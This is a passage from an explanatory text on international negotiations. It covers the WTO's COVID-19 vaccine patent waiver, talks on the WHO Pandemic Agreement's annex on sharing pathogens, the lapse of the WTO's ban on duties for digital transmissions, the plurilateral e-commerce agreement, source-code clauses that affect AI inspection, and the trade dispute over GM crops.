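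The pandemic tested the Article 31bis process again. In 2021 Bolivia told the WTO that it wanted to import vaccines, and a Canadian firm, Biolyse, agreed to supply up to 15 million doses of a copy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But Canada never added COVID-19 vaccines to its list of products eligible for export licences, so Bolivia never received the doses. India and South Africa had already called the process "cumbersome and lengthy" in their waiver request.

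### Twenty months of talks

Members first debated the request on 16 October 2020, for three hours. Most of its supporters were developing and least-developed countries, according to KEI's *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)* (2020), an account by a group that campaigns for access to medicines. The United States, the EU, Britain, Switzerland and Japan opposed it, and Brazil did too at first. According to Think Global Health, opponents considered the waiver unnecessary and counterproductive. They argued that firms were already licensing their vaccines voluntarily, and that weaker intellectual property rights would discourage research before the next pandemic.

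The proposal eventually had 65 co-sponsors and more than 100 supporters, according to South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022). If consensus fails, WTO rules allow three quarters of the members to grant a waiver, which at the time meant 123 of 164. The sponsors may not have had that many votes, and in practice members decide waivers by consensus anyway.

The United States changed its position on 5 May 2021, when the Biden administration announced that it would support a waiver for vaccines. Lacenere notes in *WTO Authorizes Partial TRIPS Waiver For Covid-19 Vaccines* that the announcement did not mention tests, medicines or protective equipment. Later that month the sponsors, by then including the African Group and the group of least-developed countries, revised their text to ask for a waiver of at least three years. The EU still refused to suspend patents, and in June it proposed instead that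 governments limit export bans, encourage voluntary licences and clarify the existing rules on compulsory licences. The EU, India, South Africa and the United States then worked out a compromise, which members received in May 2022. Ministers adopted a version of it on 17 June that largely followed the EU's approach.

Fearon's model of bargaining helps to explain both the delay and the result. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses and had vaccinated most of their adults by the autumn of 2021, so they lost little by waiting. Meanwhile, the waiver became less valuable to its sponsors with every month that passed.

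### What the decision changed

The table compares the original request with WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

| Term | Request, October 2020 | Decision, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Patents, copyright, industrial designs, undisclosed information | Patents, plus a clarification that the protection of test data need not delay a vaccine's approval |
| Legal effect | Suspends the duty to grant or enforce these rights | Governments may license patents under Article 31 without its export limit |
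| Products | Anything to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines, with their ingredients and processes |
| Who may use it | Every member | Developing-country members |
| Payment to the owner | None required | Adequate remuneration, which may reflect a humanitarian purpose |
| Exports | No limit | Any share of output, but only to other developing-country members, which must try to prevent re-export |
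| Duration | Number of years left blank; until most of the world was immune | Five years, with a possible extension |
| WTO complaints | None allowed | Not allowed if they allege harm without a breach |

*The WTO TRIPS Decision on COVID 19 Vaccines* (2022) explains that the decision lifts only one obligation, the export limit in Article 31(f). Most of the rest restates what governments could already do, such as skipping negotiations with the patent owner in an emergency. The campaign group KEI called the decision a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022). It is still simpler than Article 31bis, since an exporter can license first and report the quantities and destinations afterwards.

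But the decision also encourages developing countries that can already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use it. China, which had more capacity than any other developing country, had made such a promise in May 2022. Ministers therefore wanted to leave out the countries best placed to export under the decision.

No government appears to have used the decision, which lapses in June 2027 unless members extend it. Members had also given themselves six months to decide whether it should also cover tests and treatments. They missed that deadline in December 2022, while the United States asked its International Trade Commission to study the market. The commission reported in October 2023, and in February 2024 the WTO's council on TRIPS gave up on reaching consensus.

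### Whether patents were the obstacle

The sponsors' case was strongest for simple products. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said that treatment providers and governments had run into intellectual property barriers over masks, ventilator valves and reagents for test kits. A competent manufacturer can copy such goods, and most pills, once the law allows it. In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer licensed their COVID-19 antivirals to generic firms through the UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool. Pfizer's licence covered 95 countries but excluded Brazil and Argentina, among others. Patients in the excluded countries could have gained from a wider waiver.

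Vaccines are harder to copy, because a patent does not contain everything a factory needs to know. Moderna came close to testing this in October 2020, when it promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, six days after India and South Africa made their request. No other firm brought a copy to market. By February 2022, Afrigen, a South African company in a programme supported by the World Health Organization (WHO), had made a small laboratory batch of a copy from public information, without Moderna's help, but this was still a long way from an approved vaccine.

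The Moderna test is imperfect because other companies owned patents on parts of the technology, and a firm that built a factory could not be sure what would happen after the pandemic. The requested waiver would also have covered trade secrets. It would have let governments stop protecting Moderna's secrets, but it could not have made Moderna's engineers explain them.

AstraZeneca took the opposite approach and gave the Serum Institute of India both a licence and the know-how. Serum made more than a billion doses, but two problems that a waiver would not have solved still hindered supply. In April 2021 Serum's chief executive publicly asked the United States to release raw materials that American factories had first claim on. That spring India also stopped most vaccine exports during its own outbreak, which cut off the main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

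Know-how, materials and export bans probably mattered more than patents for vaccines in 2021. WTO members relaxed the patent rules for vaccines, where a licence helps least, but could not agree to do so for pills and tests, where patents mattered more and a licence would therefore have helped more.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

In December 2021, while WTO members were arguing over the waiver, the WHO's member states agreed at the World Health Assembly to begin separate talks on a treaty for future pandemics. Developing countries wanted more secure access to vaccines, and in exchange they could offer pathogen samples and genetic data.

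Scientists need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to design tests and vaccines. Countries do not always have good reason to supply them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories after an Australian firm used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not have been able to afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which vaccine makers that receive samples of pandemic influenza promise some of their output in return, but it did not cover coronaviruses. Sharing information about a pathogen can also lead to travel bans, which other governments imposed on southern Africa within days of South African scientists reporting the Omicron variant in November 2021.

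The Pandemic Agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) would extend this exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential. A country that finds one would share samples and sequences through a system coordinated by the WHO. Manufacturers in the system would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic, each would aim to provide 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it made them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need.

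The pandemic agreement is much weaker on technology transfer. According to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators got stuck in a final session of more than 24 hours on whether governments could require firms to share what they know. They settled on transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as voluntary. Countries with large drug industries had also defended voluntary transfer in the dispute over the waiver.

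### The annex that holds up the treaty

Negotiators had agreed on the 20% but not on which pathogens would count, what the contracts would require or who would hold the samples and data. They had already missed a deadline in May 2024, so they moved these details into an annex, and the Assembly adopted the rest on 20 May 2025. A committee had voted for it the day before by 124 to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Italy and Poland. Some governments abstained because the annex was unfinished, according to Third World Network (2025).

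This produced an adopted text but not a treaty. Under the resolution, states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex (WHO, 2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The arrangement resembles the WTO's single undertaking. Without this link to the annex, developing countries might have taken on duties to monitor disease while still waiting for their share of the vaccines.

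A working group missed its May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and the Assembly gave it another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models under discussion by July. Under the African Group's version, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a contract with the WHO before using them. The EU's version also includes binding contracts, but differs on where samples and data are held and when a user starts to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether to write complete contracts into the annex or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO to negotiate the rest with each firm.

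Governments also disagree about smaller outbreaks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without promising any vaccines at that stage. Many governments, mostly from developed countries, also want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, since their scientists may find a virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate danger to people.

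Developing countries insist on contracts because they would share pathogen sequences months before receiving vaccines in return. They cannot take a sequence back once they have shared it, and when the vaccines are ready, the governments that host the factories have the most reason to keep them. Retaliation would come too late, as with the broken power-sharing deals after civil wars. Algeria, speaking for the African Group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

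Contracts with manufacturers would only partly solve this problem. Serum had already agreed to supply COVAX when India halted exports, and a contract between a firm and the WHO would not stop a government from halting exports again. The agreement only recognises that emergency trade measures, such as export restrictions, should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

Developing countries also have less to bargain with than they might seem to. Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020 from a genome that scientists had posted online, without a sample of the virus. Some governments argue that manufacturers will be able to find sequences anyway. According to Cullinan, Pakistan replied that being able to find a sequence somewhere is not the same as having traceable access under agreed rules, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

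The United States is not part of the agreement. President Trump announced the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, four months before the Assembly adopted the agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. American firms could in principle still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government would have no obligation under the agreement to let the doses leave the country. Pfizer and Moderna are both American, so the 20% would amount to considerably less without them.

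The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair said the talks had made considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, before the Assembly meets in May 2027.

### Agreement after the peak

Both negotiations started because of an emergency and produced a text after the worst of it. When India and South Africa made their request, COVID-19 had killed about a million people. Reported deaths peaked at around 100,000 a week in January 2021 and had fallen below 10,000 by the time ministers reached their decision. Vaccines were no longer scarce either. Serum had stopped making its COVID-19 vaccine in December 2021 for lack of orders, and Aspen, a South African firm with a licence from Johnson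 & Johnson, could not find buyers for its version. Fewer than one in five people in low-income countries had received a dose, but by then the main difficulty was delivering vaccines and persuading people to take them. A manufacturer that needed a year to start production under the decision would have produced its first doses in June 2023, a month after the WHO declared the global emergency over.

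The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement two years after that declaration. This is less obviously too late, because the treaty is for the next pandemic. Negotiating between emergencies should also make agreement easier, since nobody knows where the next dangerous pathogen will appear, and shared uncertainty can help states agree. But governments do know which countries have the vaccine factories. A government with a large drug industry can be fairly confident that it will be the one giving up doses, so uncertainty about the pathogen does little to help it agree with the countries that would receive them.

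Without an emergency there is also less pressure to finish. Some delegations told Third World Network in September 2026 that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. The same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning from one of the agreement's architects about the risks of further delay. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, has urged governments to accept a system that works and improve it later. Countries that expect to supply the samples would then have to trust that the improvements will come before the next pandemic.

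## Digital trade at the WTO

The WTO's members made their first rule on digital trade when there was little of it. In May 1998 ministers declared that their governments would continue not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloaded from another country. Governments weren't collecting such duties, so they gave up no revenue by promising this, and the promise ran only until the next ministerial conference. Members renewed it repeatedly while the trade it covered grew to include films, music, games and perhaps cloud computing. In March 2026, at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they failed to renew it.

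### What the ban covered

Ministers never defined an electronic transmission. Customs officers can charge duty on a film that crosses a border on a disc, as they would on any other good. When the same film is streamed, the ban on duties might cover the film itself or only the signal that carries it. Indonesia prefers the narrower reading, and in 2018 it added software and other digital products to its tariff schedule, though at a rate of zero. The United States, which prefers the broader reading, proposed a definition in late 2025 that "includes the content of the transmission" (Jose and Kaukab, 2025, *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*).

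The ban applied only to customs duties, so governments could still charge value-added tax on foreign and domestic downloads alike. Its supporters argue that such taxes can replace the lost tariffs, and that duties on purely digital products would be expensive to collect. Opponents, notably India and South Africa, answer that many poor countries don't yet have the systems to tax foreign sellers. They also worry about physical goods being replaced by files. If a factory imports a design file and prints a spare part on site, the government no longer collects duty on the part. Some governments also want to be able to protect their young digital firms with tariffs.

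### Why the revenue estimates differ

The best-known estimates come from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In a 2019 paper for UNCTAD, the economist Rashmi Banga put the potential loss at about $10 billion a year for developing countries and around $0.3 billion for rich ones. In 2023, OECD economists estimated the average loss at about 0.7% of customs revenue, or 0.1% of all government revenue.

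Part of the gap comes from how the figures are presented, since $10 billion spread over more than a hundred countries can be a small share of their budgets. But the methods also differ. Banga started with 49 types of product that used to travel on physical media, including films, printed matter, recorded music and video games. She assumed that trade in them would have kept growing at its earlier rate, and treated the shortfall in physical imports as imports that had moved online. She then applied each country's bound tariff, which is the highest rate WTO rules allow it to charge. The OECD's economists used the tariffs that governments actually charge, which are often much lower, especially between countries with a trade agreement.

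These choices greatly affect the estimated revenue loss. For example, a country might import digital products worth 100, a third of them from partners that pay no duty. Its bound tariff is 30%, but it charges 8%, and buyers would cut their purchases by a tenth if prices rose. Applying the bound tariff to all the imports gives a loss of 30. Applying the 8% rate, and excluding the duty-free imports and the lost purchases, gives 4.8.

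The OECD's approach is probably the better guide to what a finance ministry would collect next year. Banga's estimates how much governments could collect if they used all the freedom WTO rules give them, which they also care about. Neither figure measures a country's overall gain from ending the ban, because its own consumers and firms would pay much of the duty. Both estimates would also be too low if the ban covers services, such as cloud computing, that never had a physical form.

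### Complaints about lawful measures

By 2026 the duty ban had become tied to a promise about intellectual property. WTO members can normally complain about a measure that breaks no rule if it cancels a benefit they had reason to expect from an agreement. Lawyers call this a non-violation complaint. Chile, for example, won such a case under GATT in 1950 after Australia stopped subsidising a fertiliser imported from Chile but continued to subsidise a competing one. A government that loses a non-violation complaint doesn't have to withdraw the measure but must make some adjustment, which can include compensation.

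TRIPS suspended these complaints for its first five years while members worked out how they should apply to intellectual property. Members never agreed, and kept extending the suspension from one conference to the next. The United States and Switzerland want to allow the complaints, which they regard as an ordinary part of WTO law. India and many other developing countries fear challenges to measures such as price caps on patented medicines. The patent owner's government could argue that a cap, even though it leaves the patent in place, takes away the profit the owner expected from it. Opponents add that TRIPS sets minimum standards and is not an exchange of market access, so it's hard to say what benefit a member could have expected.

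Both standstills came up for renewal at the same conferences. The United States wanted the duty ban and disliked the standstill on TRIPS complaints, while India's preferences were the reverse. Each could block what the other wanted, so renewing the two together gave both sides a reason to agree. This simple form of issue linkage worked as long as neither side asked for much more than the other.

### Yaoundé

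The United States went to Yaoundé seeking a permanent ban on duties. It had been writing support for one into its bilateral trade deals, including those with the EU, Japan and Malaysia. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group had proposed renewing the ban until the next conference, as usual. The deadline was also firmer than before, because ministers at the previous conference, in Abu Dhabi in 2024, had stated for the first time that the ban would expire at the following conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

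The United States then retreated to ten years and later to more than four, according to Kanth (2026), in *MC14*. Kanth relied on unnamed participants and wrote for the news service of Third World Network, which is critical of American trade policy. But the US government acknowledged revising its offers. The official drafting a compromise listed options of four to six years, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

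Other governments wanted something in return for agreeing to a longer ban. The African Group drafted an extension of the ban to June 2031 and wanted four more years of the African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American law that gives many African exports duty-free access. Kanth's sources said Washington had offered to extend the law only in return for a permanent ban. India was willing to accept four or five years and proposed continuing the standstill on TRIPS complaints until the conference after next. The United States, supported by Switzerland and apparently Britain, refused to extend that standstill at all.

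By the final day most members could accept a ban on duties until 31 December 2030. Brazil would not go beyond two years, and several hours of talks with the Americans failed to move either side. Turkey also insisted on two years unless it got something in return on agriculture and other subjects. The German broadcaster DW reported that Brazil wanted four years, but USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the American account, complains that the WTO could not extend the ban "for longer than two years", which fits Kanth's two-year figure.

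The American statement counted 164 members in favour of the 2030 date and blamed Brazil and Turkey for the impasse. The members counted in favour were not necessarily enthusiastic. Some African and South American governments told Kanth that they valued the ban less than the United States did, had held out to get something in return, and in the end lacked the influence to block it.

Both standstills lapsed. Ministers had agreed on a plan for talks on WTO reform, but its adoption depended on a deal over digital duties, so it went back to Geneva unadopted. Most ministers left after about two days, before the decisions began. Cameroon later complained about this in a paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

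Several small countries thought members would have renewed the ban for two years without much trouble if the United States had asked for that. Fearon's bargaining model suggests why asking for a permanent ban was risky. A government that dislikes a two-year renewal has little reason to fight it, because it can reopen the question soon. A permanent ban would remove that chance and deprive opponents of a concession they could offer at every conference. Turkey was trying to offer it in return for progress on farm trade.

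Neither side had much to fear from a lapse. The United States had already secured promises from most of its main trading partners not to tax American transmissions. Brazil could wait for a better offer without losing revenue, since the lapse only gave it more options.

### Since the lapse

Ministers had also failed to renew the ban at Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, and members later restored it both times. This time the task went to the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences. The Council was still deadlocked at its meeting of 6–7 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. Third World Network reported that a group led by the United States still favoured the 2030 date, which the group said "worked for nearly all WTO Members".

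Nineteen members have formed their own duty-free pact. John Denton, head of the International Chamber of Commerce, considered it a temporary fix, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. The General Council met again in October but took no decision on the lapsed ban, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. On 30 November, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned that negotiations in general were moving too slowly, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

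The lapse does not create any tariffs. A government that wants to tax downloads at the border must first decide what to tax and how to value it, and many governments have promised in other trade agreements not to do so. Members can now also bring non-violation complaints under TRIPS, but these are less of a threat than they once were, because a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The larger loss may be certainty, since the ban might return at any meeting. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO members try to close gap between US, India* (2026), Microsoft's director of customs and trade affairs said that businesses need predictability.

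### A separate agreement

Some governments had long wanted broader rules than a temporary ban on duties. At Buenos Aires in December 2017, 71 members announced exploratory talks on electronic commerce. They began formal negotiations in January 2019, joined by China and led by Australia, Japan and Singapore. The group eventually grew to 91 members, 82 of which supported a nearly final text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024.

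The United States did not, and its ambassador mentioned unresolved problems with the exception for essential security. Jose and Kaukab explain that the United States wanted each government to judge for itself when its security was at stake, without the possibility of a challenge at the WTO.

Participants wanted to add the agreement to Annex 4, the part of the WTO's rulebook for plurilateral agreements, so that they could use the WTO's dispute system and staff. Adding an agreement requires consensus. In February 2025, participants asked the General Council to add theirs, but seven members objected: Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey. A second request that December also failed.

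Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey had taken part in the talks, but Indonesia and Turkey objected to a permanent duty ban, and Brazil thought the agreement offered developing countries too little help. The agreement gives developing countries up to seven years to carry out provisions they find difficult, but rich countries have only a loose duty to "facilitate" assistance. Under the investment agreement that India blocked in Yaoundé, by contrast, a developing country can postpone some obligations until it receives help.

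India and Bangladesh were more concerned about the WTO itself. India feared that the agreement would undermine the talks on electronic commerce that all members had authorised in 1998. Bangladesh worried that a general shift towards plurilateral deals, which include only some members, would sideline subjects such as agriculture on which poorer countries want progress. In a plurilateral negotiation, the majority has less reason to compromise because it can tell a dissatisfied government to stay out.

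Supporters reply that governments that dislike the agreement are protected because they can stay out of it. They also argue that small governments could influence one agreement among dozens of countries more easily than a patchwork of bilateral deals. But outsiders could lose duty-free treatment, because with the general ban on duties gone, participants would owe it under the agreement only to one another.

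### Going ahead without consensus

The participants had several ways around the veto, but each had a drawback. They could have written the rules into their individual WTO commitments, as some members did with rules on licensing service firms, but the digital rules spanned separate agreements on goods and services. A political declaration would have needed no consensus, but nobody could have enforced it. A treaty outside the WTO would have needed its own staff and way of settling disputes.

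On 28 March 2026, in Yaoundé, 66 WTO members issued the *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Its annex copies the WTO's dispute rules into the agreement, gives a committee of the parties the job that the whole membership would normally do, and sends appeals to arbitrators. The participants still want the agreement added to the WTO's Annex 4, which would end these arrangements.

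The 66 members, with the EU counted as 27, accounted for about 70% of global trade, according to the *Joint press release* (2026) published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. There are now 67, including China, Japan and Britain but not the United States, India, Brazil or Indonesia. The agreement takes effect after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so only 18 others are needed. Participants hope to reach that number by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Switzerland's public consultation on joining runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

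### Who may keep the treaty

Every treaty needs a depositary, who keeps the original text, receives the acceptances and tells the parties when the treaty enters into force. The participants gave this job to the WTO's director-general, Okonjo-Iweala, who accepted. The work is mostly clerical, but the General Council argued about it in May, July and October 2026.

Pakistan objected that participants in the agreement were using the director-general's office and the WTO's staff without consulting the other members, after failing to win their consensus, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). It had no complaint about the agreement's content, but thought this use of the WTO undermined members' control of the organisation and prejudged the talks on reform. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had, questioned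 the new committee, and warned of a precedent with "fundamental ramifications". India's veto over plurilateral agreements is less effective if a group it blocks can still get much of what it asked for.

Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity?*, makes the legal argument that Director-General Okonjo-Iweala exceeded her mandate and broke with past practice by committing WTO money and staff to a non-WTO agreement. The United States and Brazil joined the criticism in July, even though the United States normally supports plurilateral deals.

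According to Third World Network, the WTO's secretariat replied that international law and United Nations practice supported her decision, and that nothing in the WTO Agreement "precludes" her from serving. China and Singapore defended the interim arrangements. The participants circulated written answers to India's questions on 24 September. Their declaration had already addressed part of the complaint, since the agreement places no obligations on outsiders, and any WTO member may join it or observe the committee. In October the United States repeated that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to act as depositary, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

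The Vienna Convention lets states choose an organisation's chief administrative officer as depositary, but it doesn't settle whether the organisation permits the officer to accept. Under the WTO Agreement, ministers define the director-general's powers. In practice members would decide that by consensus too, so the participants can block an order for the director-general to stop, just as India can keep the agreement out of Annex 4.

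### What the participants left out

The agreement is least demanding where governments disagreed most.

| Subject | What parties must do |
|---|---|
| Customs duties | Charge none on transmissions between parties, including their content; review the rule in the fifth year |
| Signatures and contracts | Not reject them solely because they are electronic, apart from exceptions in national law |
| Customs forms | Offer and accept electronic versions, with some exceptions |
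| Personal data | Have laws that protect it, of whatever kind they choose |
| Cybersecurity | Try to build capacity and cooperate |
| Open access to the internet | Recognise its benefits; no action required |
| Data flows, local storage, source code, encryption | Nothing; possible subjects for later talks |

As with the treaty on design applications, governments found it easiest to agree on paperwork. Rules on data are more divisive. A ban on restricting data flows would help companies, most of them American, that serve the world from a few data centres, but it would limit governments that want to keep data within their borders for privacy, security or industrial policy. The EU wanted to protect its privacy law, and China keeps extensive controls on data leaving the country.

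The United States was once the main advocate of free data flows and of limits on demands for source code. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for these proposals, saying it wanted room for its own debate about regulating technology companies. Jose and Kaukab write that this led negotiators to remove the provisions on data altogether. The reversal is an example of how uncertainty can prevent agreement on a new technology. American officials did not yet know which rules they would want at home, and a treaty might have prohibited some of them.

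### Source code and the inspection of AI systems

Source code is the text programmers write to tell software what to do. Companies usually keep it secret, and fear that a government could demand it as a condition of selling in its market and then pass it to a local competitor. Several trade agreements therefore ban such demands. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids a government to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software.

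Such a clause could also hinder a government that wants to inspect AI systems for safety. Suppose it requires every developer of a powerful AI model to give a public testing institute access to the model's code before release. This makes access a condition of sale, which the clause forbids unless an exception applies. The North American agreement has an exception that lets a regulator or court obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or legal proceeding, if it protects the code from disclosure. A test of one named model might qualify. A standing rule for all models is less likely to qualify, as is a rule giving access to independent researchers, who are neither regulators nor courts.

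Defenders of these clauses can point out that governments also have general exceptions for health, safety and national security, and that a company will probably cooperate more readily if it trusts that its code will stay secret. A government can also learn a lot about an AI model by running it, without reading any code. But a government may discover how far the exceptions extend only after another government has challenged its law.

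It's also unclear how much of an AI system counts as source code. People write the programs that train and run a model, but much of its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An inspector might want the weights, the training records and the company's own test results more than the code. A clause that protects only source code might leave the weights open to inspection, while one that also protects algorithms could lead to disputes over whether it covers the weights. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids some of this uncertainty within the EU by letting regulators demand source code in certain circumstances.

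By leaving out source code, the participants in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce avoided adding another restriction on inspections, but many of them have accepted one elsewhere. Australia, Japan, Singapore and Britain belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose source-code clause covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. Source code is also among the unfinished issues that the Agreement on Electronic Commerce allows its parties to reopen. They must hold a first review within two years of the agreement's entry into force, which would be by mid-2029 if they meet their target.

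## Genetically modified crops, two treaties and one trade dispute

Governments could not agree about data flows, so they left them out of the agreement on digital trade. They disagreed just as much about genetically modified (GM) crops but wrote rules anyway, in two treaties that are hard to reconcile. Scientists make a GM crop by adding or changing genes in a laboratory, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or produces a protein that kills insects. Under WTO rules, a government that is unsure whether such a crop is safe can keep it out only provisionally, while it looks for better evidence. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000, lets a government refuse the crop without committing to look for that evidence.

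### American and European rules

In 1986 American officials decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate the products of genetic engineering. The Food and Drug Administration added in 1992 that it would judge food from a new plant variety by its characteristics rather than by how the variety was made. GM maize that matched ordinary maize in nutrients, toxins and allergens, apart from the added trait, generally needed no special approval as food. Regulators call this comparison substantial equivalence.

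European governments based their rules on the method used to make a crop. A 1990 directive required developers to get approval before releasing any genetically modified organism, however similar it was to an existing plant, and a 1997 regulation did much the same for GM food. European officials also relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that a government may act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established it. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year, British ministers had admitted that some people had probably died from BSE, a cattle disease the ministers had long described as harmless to humans.

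Test results alone cannot show which approach is right. Suppose a GM crop brings a benefit of 1 per field, and damage would cost 100 in any field where it occurred. Growing the crop is worthwhile if fewer than 1% of fields are damaged. After 300 test fields without damage, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A government that puts the cost at 1,000 instead of 100, or the benefit at 0.1 instead of 1, needs a rate below 0.1%, and about 3,000 undamaged fields for the same confidence. Europe was closer to the government that sees a smaller benefit, because the early GM crops mainly cut costs for farmers in exporting countries and offered European shoppers little.

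Both sides would have gained from a common rule, because a shipload of maize mixes grain from many farms and a single unapproved variety can keep the whole cargo out. But the American approach would have required Europeans to accept crops they distrusted, while the European approach would have required American farmers to keep their GM grain separate or wait for approval.

### The WTO's rules on safety measures

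The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Each government can choose how much risk to accept, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and cannot maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence". The assessment must evaluate how likely a pest or disease is to spread, or what harm a substance in food could do. Governments must also complete approval procedures without undue delay.

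If there is too little evidence for an assessment, a government may act provisionally on what it knows, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In a 1998 case about European restrictions on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body also held that a government acting in good faith may rely on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. The EU still lost the case, but it kept its ban and accepted the American tariffs that followed.

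### The Miami Group and the Cartagena Protocol

In November 1995, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting species and habitats, set up a working group on GM organisms (*Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, 2000). Most developing countries wanted a right to consent before any GM organism, including grain, crossed their borders. The EU wanted a clear statement of precaution and did not want the new treaty to rank below the WTO's rules.

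Six grain exporters, known as the Miami Group, opposed them: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay. They would accept prior consent for seeds, but not for grain meant for food or animal feed. They also wanted a clause protecting their rights under the WTO. The United States was not a party to the convention, so it had no vote, but it negotiated actively. The talks collapsed at Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when the Miami Group rejected a package that most other governments would have accepted. Governments finished the text in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

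| Subject | What the exporters obtained | What the importers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and other organisms for release | Risk assessments must be scientifically sound | The importer must consent before the first shipment, and normally has 270 days to decide |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | No prior consent; governments announce their approvals in a shared database | They may still restrict imports under national law; documents must state that a cargo "may contain" GM organisms |
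| Lack of scientific certainty | No mention of an automatic right to refuse | Uncertainty need not stop a government from refusing, with no duty to seek more evidence |
| Relation to the WTO | No change to rights under existing treaties | The Protocol does not rank below those treaties |

The last row comes from two consecutive sentences in the preamble, and negotiators settled the argument over the WTO by including both. In the text published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2020), the first states that the Protocol implies no change in the parties' existing rights and obligations. The second adds that this is "not intended to subordinate" the Protocol to other agreements. Each side could cite the sentence it preferred. The European Commission (2000) told EU governments that the Community had achieved all its main objectives.

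The Protocol took effect on 11 September 2003 and now has more than 170 parties, including the EU, China and Brazil. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have never joined, so it does not bind several of the countries that export the most GM grain.

### The case against the EU

EU governments stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999, several declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. According to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, written by advocates of farm trade, the EU approved nine products in four years and then none in the next five.

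In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina began a WTO case against the EU, known as EC-Biotech because the EU was then called the European Communities at the WTO. They challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular products, and bans that individual EU countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. American officials also complained that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM products and research, according to an UNCTAD study of the dispute.

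WTO panels usually aim to finish in six months. This one took three years, partly because all the parties asked for more time and partly because it consulted scientists. The governments submitted more than 3,100 documents. The panel complained at length about the number in its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), which is over a thousand pages long.

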